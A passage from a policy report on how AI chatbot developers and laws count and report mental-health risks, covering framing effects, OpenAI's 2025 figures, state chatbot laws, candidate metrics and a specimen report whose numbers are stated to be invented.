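Later experiments also found that the time period used to state a risk affects how risky it seems, but the direction of the effect varied. *When a Day Means More than a Year* (Chandran and Menon, 2004) found that people felt more at risk from an illness when they read how often it strikes each day rather than each year. *How to Make a Risk Seem Riskier* (Bonner and Newell, 2008) found the opposite for causes of death. Participants rated a risk as higher when they read that it caused, for example, 36,500 deaths a year instead of 100 a day. A developer therefore can't assume that either a daily or a yearly total will alarm people more.

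The evidence on longer periods is more consistent when the figure is a probability. Keller, Siegrist and Gutscher (2006) found that people saw more danger in a flood risk given for several decades than in the equivalent risk for one year. Readers seem to need the figure for the longer period because they are bad at calculating it themselves. When Shaklee and Fischhoff (1990) asked people about contraceptive failure over several years, many didn't realise that the risk accumulates, and those who did tended to underestimate how much.

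Counts can also seem more threatening than percentages. Yamagishi (1997) found that people rated cancer as riskier when told that it kills 1,286 out of 10,000 people than when told that it kills 24.14 out of 100, although the second rate is almost twice as high. Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000) asked clinicians whether to discharge a psychiatric patient. When told that 20 out of every 100 similar patients commit an act of violence, 41 percent refused, compared with 21 percent when told that such patients have a 20 percent chance of doing so.

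People tend to rate a risk of "1 in 12" as higher than "10 in 120", though Sirota and colleagues (2014) found a smaller difference than earlier research had suggested. Even the smaller difference is a good reason to use the same denominator, such as 100,000 interactions, for every rate in a report.

None of these experiments used AI risks, so their results may not carry over to chatbots. Researchers could test this cheaply by telling randomly assigned groups the same chatbot's risk per message, per user-year or as a yearly total, without any slogan, and comparing how much each group uses it.

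### "Extremely rare" and over a million people a week

OpenAI's figures from October 2025 show how much the choice of unit can change the message. The company gave the shares of weekly users and messages that showed signs of psychosis, mania or plans for self-harm, and described such conversations as extremely rare. Platformer multiplied the user shares by more than 800 million weekly users and got 560,000 people with signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million whose conversations indicated plans to harm themselves. It said the numbers may look low as percentages but are "disturbingly large in absolute terms".

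Both descriptions fit the same data. Slovic and colleagues describe a similar disagreement between motorists, who consider one trip, and safety officials, who consider all trips by everyone. They thought each side had some justification for its answer to its own question. A ChatGPT user who wants to know how common such conversations are can use the percentage, while a crisis line planning its staffing needs the number of people. If a company publishes only the percentage, it leaves journalists to calculate the number of people, and they may not know what conclusions that number can support.

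Comparing figures for different periods can also mislead readers. Platformer mentioned that 12.6 percent of Americans aged 18 to 25 seriously considered suicide in 2024. That share is 84 times as high as OpenAI's 0.15 percent, but it covers a year instead of a week, describes a younger population, and comes from what people report in a survey instead of what they write to a chatbot. A reader who overlooked these differences might conclude that ChatGPT users are unusually unlikely to have suicidal thoughts. OpenAI could have made this mistake less likely by printing the period next to each percentage and warning readers not to compare the percentages with yearly surveys.

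### What chatbot laws ask companies to count

Twelve US states have passed laws on companion chatbots (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*). All require operators to detect users who mention suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer them to crisis services. Some also require yearly reports.

California's SB 243 requires chatbot operators to report a count without a denominator. From July 2027, they must report each year how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year and describe their protocols for dealing with suicidal thoughts (AGORA, *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)*, 2025). The state's Office of Suicide Prevention will publish the data on its website. The report may include only the information the law lists, so operators can't add their number of users or conversations, though they could publish those figures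 elsewhere.

A count of referrals is hard to interpret because good and bad changes can both raise it. The count may double because the chatbot has twice as many users, more of them are in distress, or its classifier misses fewer of those who are. Suppose two chatbots each have 100,000 conversations with suicidal users. One refers the user to a crisis line in every conversation, while the other fails to do so in 40,000. The second chatbot is less safe but looks safer because it made only 60,000 referrals.

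An earlier version of the bill came closer to measuring the chatbot's behaviour. According to a California Legislature analysis, it would have required operators to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts in users and how often the chatbot brought up the subject itself. The enacted law still requires operators to measure suicidal thoughts with evidence-based methods, but not to report the results. If they had to report detections as well as referrals, anyone could calculate the share of detected cases that led to a referral. Neither number would include cases that the classifier missed.

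Oregon requires a similar count with fewer restrictions. The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) requires operators to publish their number of referrals on a website by the end of each year. It bars identifying personal information but doesn't limit the report to the listed items, so an operator may add a denominator. According to Miller Nash's *Oregon’s New AI Companion Law*, Washington also requires operators to publish this information online. Neither California's text nor Oregon's specifies whether the count should cover all of an operator's users or only those in the state, which readers need to know to calculate referrals per user.

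Colorado may go further and require a denominator. Its Attorney General says that operators' annual reports under the state's Chatbot Safety Act must include "any additional metrics" that are necessary. Rules proposed in August 2026 address the definition of the event. Under them, "repeated or severe crisis indicators" include recurring signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm risk (Colorado Attorney General, *ADMT Chatbot Act Rulemaking*, 2026). An operator can't recognise such a pattern if it examines each message separately. The rules aren't final, and the public can comment on them until 26 October.

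In September 2026 California also passed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, which applies to companion chatbots that children can use. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) leaves the yearly count of referrals unchanged but requires operators to assess the risks before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot. The assessment must summarise the results of any evaluation of each harm the law covers, describe the methods and cite the public benchmarks consulted. An operator that relied only on public benchmarks must justify doing so. The law doesn't prescribe a unit, so one company could summarise its results per reply and another per conversation.

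Adam's Law does use units of exposure and harm elsewhere. By default, it limits a child to one hour per session and two hours a day. Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $15,000 for an intentional one. The maximum penalty therefore depends on the number of affected children, but operators don't have to report that number. They must preserve relevant conversations for at least three years if they know that a child died or seriously self-harmed as a result.

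Independent audits may improve the evidence. The National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* explains that existing chatbots need a first audit by January 2029 and another every two years. The auditor must describe the tests the operator used to check its safeguards, and the operator must publish a high-level summary. A regulator could make these summaries more useful by asking for the number of tests, the number of failures and the failure rate in real use.

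### What AI incident laws ask for

The EU AI Act requires reports of serious incidents and ongoing monitoring. As Mengesha and colleagues explain, the reporting duty covers providers and deployers of high-risk systems, and providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. Each report can trigger an investigation, but the reports go to different authorities, and nobody has to combine or publish them. The monitoring duties require providers to collect and analyse data, but neither the Act nor the accompanying Code of Practice specifies how, so a provider could track incidents per user-year or just keep a list of complaints.

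The laws on the most advanced models are narrower. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, require a handful of developers to report catastrophic harms, security breaches and losses of control. These events should be rare enough for officials to investigate each one, so a denominator matters less. Reports under these laws won't show whether chatbots give more bad replies to people in distress, because such replies don't meet the reporting threshold.

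| Rule | What companies report | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Crisis referrals in a year | None, and the report can't include one |
| Oregon SB 1546 | Crisis referrals in a year | Not required, but allowed |
| Colorado Chatbot Safety Act | Protocols and any necessary additional metrics | Possible |
| California SB 1119 | Summaries of evaluations and audits | Not specified |
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents, one at a time | None for incidents; monitoring method left open |
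| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | Catastrophic or critical incidents, one at a time | None |

### Existing standards for reporting evaluations

Researchers have proposed voluntary standards that cover part of what these laws leave out. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell et al., 2019) asked developers to state what a model is for and to give separate results for different groups of people. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommended that developers treat test questions as a sample and publish the standard error of each score. When questions come in related groups, such as several about one text, the correct standard error can be more than three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent. STREAM (McCaslin et al., 2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, covers matters such as how testers built a test and what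 human performance they compared the results with.

These standards would improve the first step of a risk estimate, measuring the failure rate on a test. They don't cover the later steps, which are using that rate to estimate how often the system fails in use, and then estimating how many people those failures affect.

Medicine has a closer model. In 2004, Ioannidis and colleagues extended CONSORT, the standard for reporting clinical trials, to cover harms. They recommended that researchers state the denominators for their analyses of harm, give the absolute risk of each type of adverse event in each group, and use suitable measures for events that recur. Chatbot evaluators can follow most of this advice directly, although most chatbots have no comparison group.

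### Which metrics to publish

The table compares six figures that a developer could publish. All but the last can count undesired responses or, if the data exist, injuries.

| Metric | Best use | Data needed | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate per 100,000 interactions | Comparing single replies from two versions of a model | A random sample of production traffic and a grader with known errors | It falls when more programmers sign up or conversations get longer |
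| Rate per sensitive conversation | Judging how the chatbot treats people in distress | A fixed definition of "sensitive" and a check for missed cases | It falls if the company adds mild cases to the definition |
| Share of users affected per year | Telling people their average risk | Links between each user's conversations over the year | One bad reply and fifty count the same |
| Rate among the heaviest or most vulnerable users | Protecting the people most at risk | The same links, plus amount of use or signs of vulnerability | Small groups give unstable rates, and the company may choose the group after seeing the results |
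| Yearly total | Planning health services and setting priorities for regulators | An overall rate and total use | It rises with popularity even if the product gets safer |
| Upper confidence bound | Checking a limit, or reporting a test with no failures | The number of independent trials | Readers may take it for the likely rate |

A report with room for only three of these figures should include the rate per sensitive conversation, the share of users affected and the yearly total. The rate per 100,000 interactions is the easiest to measure but the least informative on its own. For agents, the unit should be the run or the deployment instead of the conversation.

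A rate among vulnerable users is probably the most valuable addition. A company should define the group before it looks at the failures, for example as the 1 percent of users with the most sensitive interactions. Otherwise it could try several definitions and publish the one that gives the lowest rate.

### A specimen report

The specimen below is a proposal, and all its numbers are invented. It combines three ideas from the sources in earlier sections: the question format by Mengesha and colleagues, the separation of sensitive from ordinary traffic, and OpenAI's practice of stating how rare a behaviour its tests can detect. It covers 13 weeks because the developer may replace the model within a year.

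| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Product | Invented chatbot, version 4, with all safeguards switched on |
| Question | Among adults who used version 4, how many received at least one undesired response in a sensitive interaction within 13 weeks? |
| Event | A reply that breaks the company's published standard for users in acute distress, whether or not harm followed |
| Period | The first 13 weeks after release |
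| User group | A random 100,000 of the 100 million adult users who allow the company to study their conversations; no minors, business accounts or temporary chats |
| Denominator | 125 million interactions, of which about 62,500 were sensitive |
| Rate in sensitive interactions | 2 percent (95 percent interval: 1.5 to 2.5 percent) |
| Rate in all interactions | 1 per 100,000 (range: 0.7 to 1.4) |
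| Forecast before release | 0.8 per 100,000 interactions |
| Users affected in 13 weeks | About 600 per 100,000 |
| Users affected in a year | Between 600 and 2,400 per 100,000 |
| Most exposed users | About 400 of the 1,000 users with the most sensitive interactions |
| Yearly total for the 100 million users | 5 million undesired responses (range: 3.5 to 7 million) |
| Injuries | No estimate, because the plausible range is too wide |
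| Detection floor | No reply openly encouraged suicide in 5,000 reviewed; the upper bound is 3 in 5,000 sensitive interactions, or 150,000 such replies a year |
| Conversion assumptions | 5,000 interactions per user-year; the same model, users and failure rate all year; failures occur only in sensitive interactions; missed sensitive interactions fail as often as detected ones |

Human reviewers read 5,000 sensitive interactions and found 100 undesired responses, which gives the 2 percent. The interval is slightly wider than the usual formula gives because some users appeared more than once. An automated grader then checked the rest of the detected sensitive interactions to estimate how many different users were affected.

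Reviewers also read 100,000 interactions that the classifier had not flagged, to check for missed cases. They found five sensitive ones, or 0.005 percent. The classifier had correctly flagged another 0.045 percent, so the estimated share of sensitive interactions is 0.05 percent. With only five missed cases, the share could be from about 0.047 to 0.057 percent. Multiplying the low ends of the two ranges together, and then the high ends, gives the range of 0.7 to 1.4 undesired responses per 100,000 interactions.

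The yearly number of affected users is given as a range because 13 weeks of data aren't enough to tell whether the 600 people affected each quarter would be the same or different. A company could narrow this range considerably by following the same users for a second quarter.

The risk also varies widely between users. Of the 1,000 most exposed users, 40 percent received at least one undesired response in 13 weeks, compared with 0.2 percent of everyone else. Reporting only the average of 0.6 percent would greatly understate the risk to the most exposed users and overstate it threefold for everyone else.

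If an evaluation finds no cases, the report should also state the detection floor. A review of 5,000 sensitive interactions could find no reply that encouraged suicide even if there were as many as 150,000 such replies a year, though the true number may be zero. To reduce that upper bound, the company's reviewers have to read more conversations or look specifically at those where such a reply is most likely.

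A short summary for the public could say that about 6 in every 1,000 users received at least one bad reply during a crisis within 13 weeks, and that all users together received about 1.25 million such replies. The first figure shows roughly how likely the average user was to receive a bad reply, and the second shows that a low percentage can still mean a large problem. Both cover the same period, so readers can compare them without converting either one.

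A report under SB 243 would instead give the number of referrals. If the invented chatbot issued a referral in every sensitive interaction it detected, these users would account for 225 million referrals a year. Readers could not work out from that number that the chatbot had also given 5 million undesired responses.

### Objections to such a report

#### Privacy

To count affected users, a company has to keep sensitive records that link each person's conversations for 13 weeks. The specimen limits these records to 1 in 1,000 users, all of whom allow the company to study their conversations. The published report contains only totals and should leave out those for very small groups, because a table showing three affected users in one small town could expose them even without names.

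A company that considers the remaining danger too great can still publish the rate per sensitive interaction and the yearly total, since neither requires linking conversations to each other. It should then state that it doesn't know how many people were affected.

#### Cost

Reading 100,000 unflagged interactions at ten seconds each takes about 280 hours. Reading 5,000 sensitive ones at five minutes each takes a little over 400. Together that is roughly 700 hours, or about four months of work for one person, and more if two clinicians judge each case. This is a minor expense for a company with 100 million users.

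Reviewing 5,000 sensitive interactions would be a heavy burden for a start-up with 10,000 users, so a small company could review 300 instead. If it found no failures, it could report an upper bound of 1 percent on its failure rate, which is far more informative than saying its chatbot is safe. Adam's Law similarly exempts companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue from audits until 2032.

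#### Gaming

Once a figure becomes a target, companies have a reason to improve the figure instead of the product. The invented developer could halve its rate per sensitive interaction by calling twice as many interactions sensitive, if the chatbot handles the added ones well. But the rate per 100,000 interactions and the yearly total would stay the same. Publishing all three figures makes this easy to notice, especially if the company has to report every change in its definitions and recalculate the previous period's results.

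Some manipulation is harder to detect. A company can write a lenient standard for replies, or train its automated grader to accept whatever the model tends to say. To detect this, outside reviewers would have to grade a sample of the same conversations. The auditors under Adam's Law will have access to the documents they need to check compliance, so they could compare an operator's published figures with its internal ones.

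Honest reporting also carries a legal risk. A company that publishes the number of affected children gives prosecutors a starting point for calculating penalties, even though an undesired response isn't necessarily a violation. Its lawyers may advise it not to count them. Voluntary standards are unlikely to overcome this incentive, which is the best argument for making the reports compulsory for every large operator.

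#### False precision

The specimen gives no estimate of injuries per year, because nobody knows how often an undesired response leads to an injury. If the chance is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10, the yearly number is between 3,500 and 700,000. Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no estimate when a plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, and this one spans a factor of 200. A table that listed 50,000 injuries a year would be misleading, because it would make weak evidence look scientific.

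The same rule could give companies an excuse not to investigate injuries. A company that abstains should therefore state in its report what data would narrow the range and when it expects to have them. In the specimen, the missing data are follow-up studies of users who received an undesired response.

It also helps to round the total. The specimen gives 5 million undesired responses, with the range, because the evidence doesn't justify distinguishing 4.9 million from 5.1 million. But uncertainty about the total is a poor reason to withhold the 2 percent, which reviewers measured directly. If a company published only vague assurances because some of its figures were uncertain, readers would have to rely on outsiders' estimates, which are usually less accurate.
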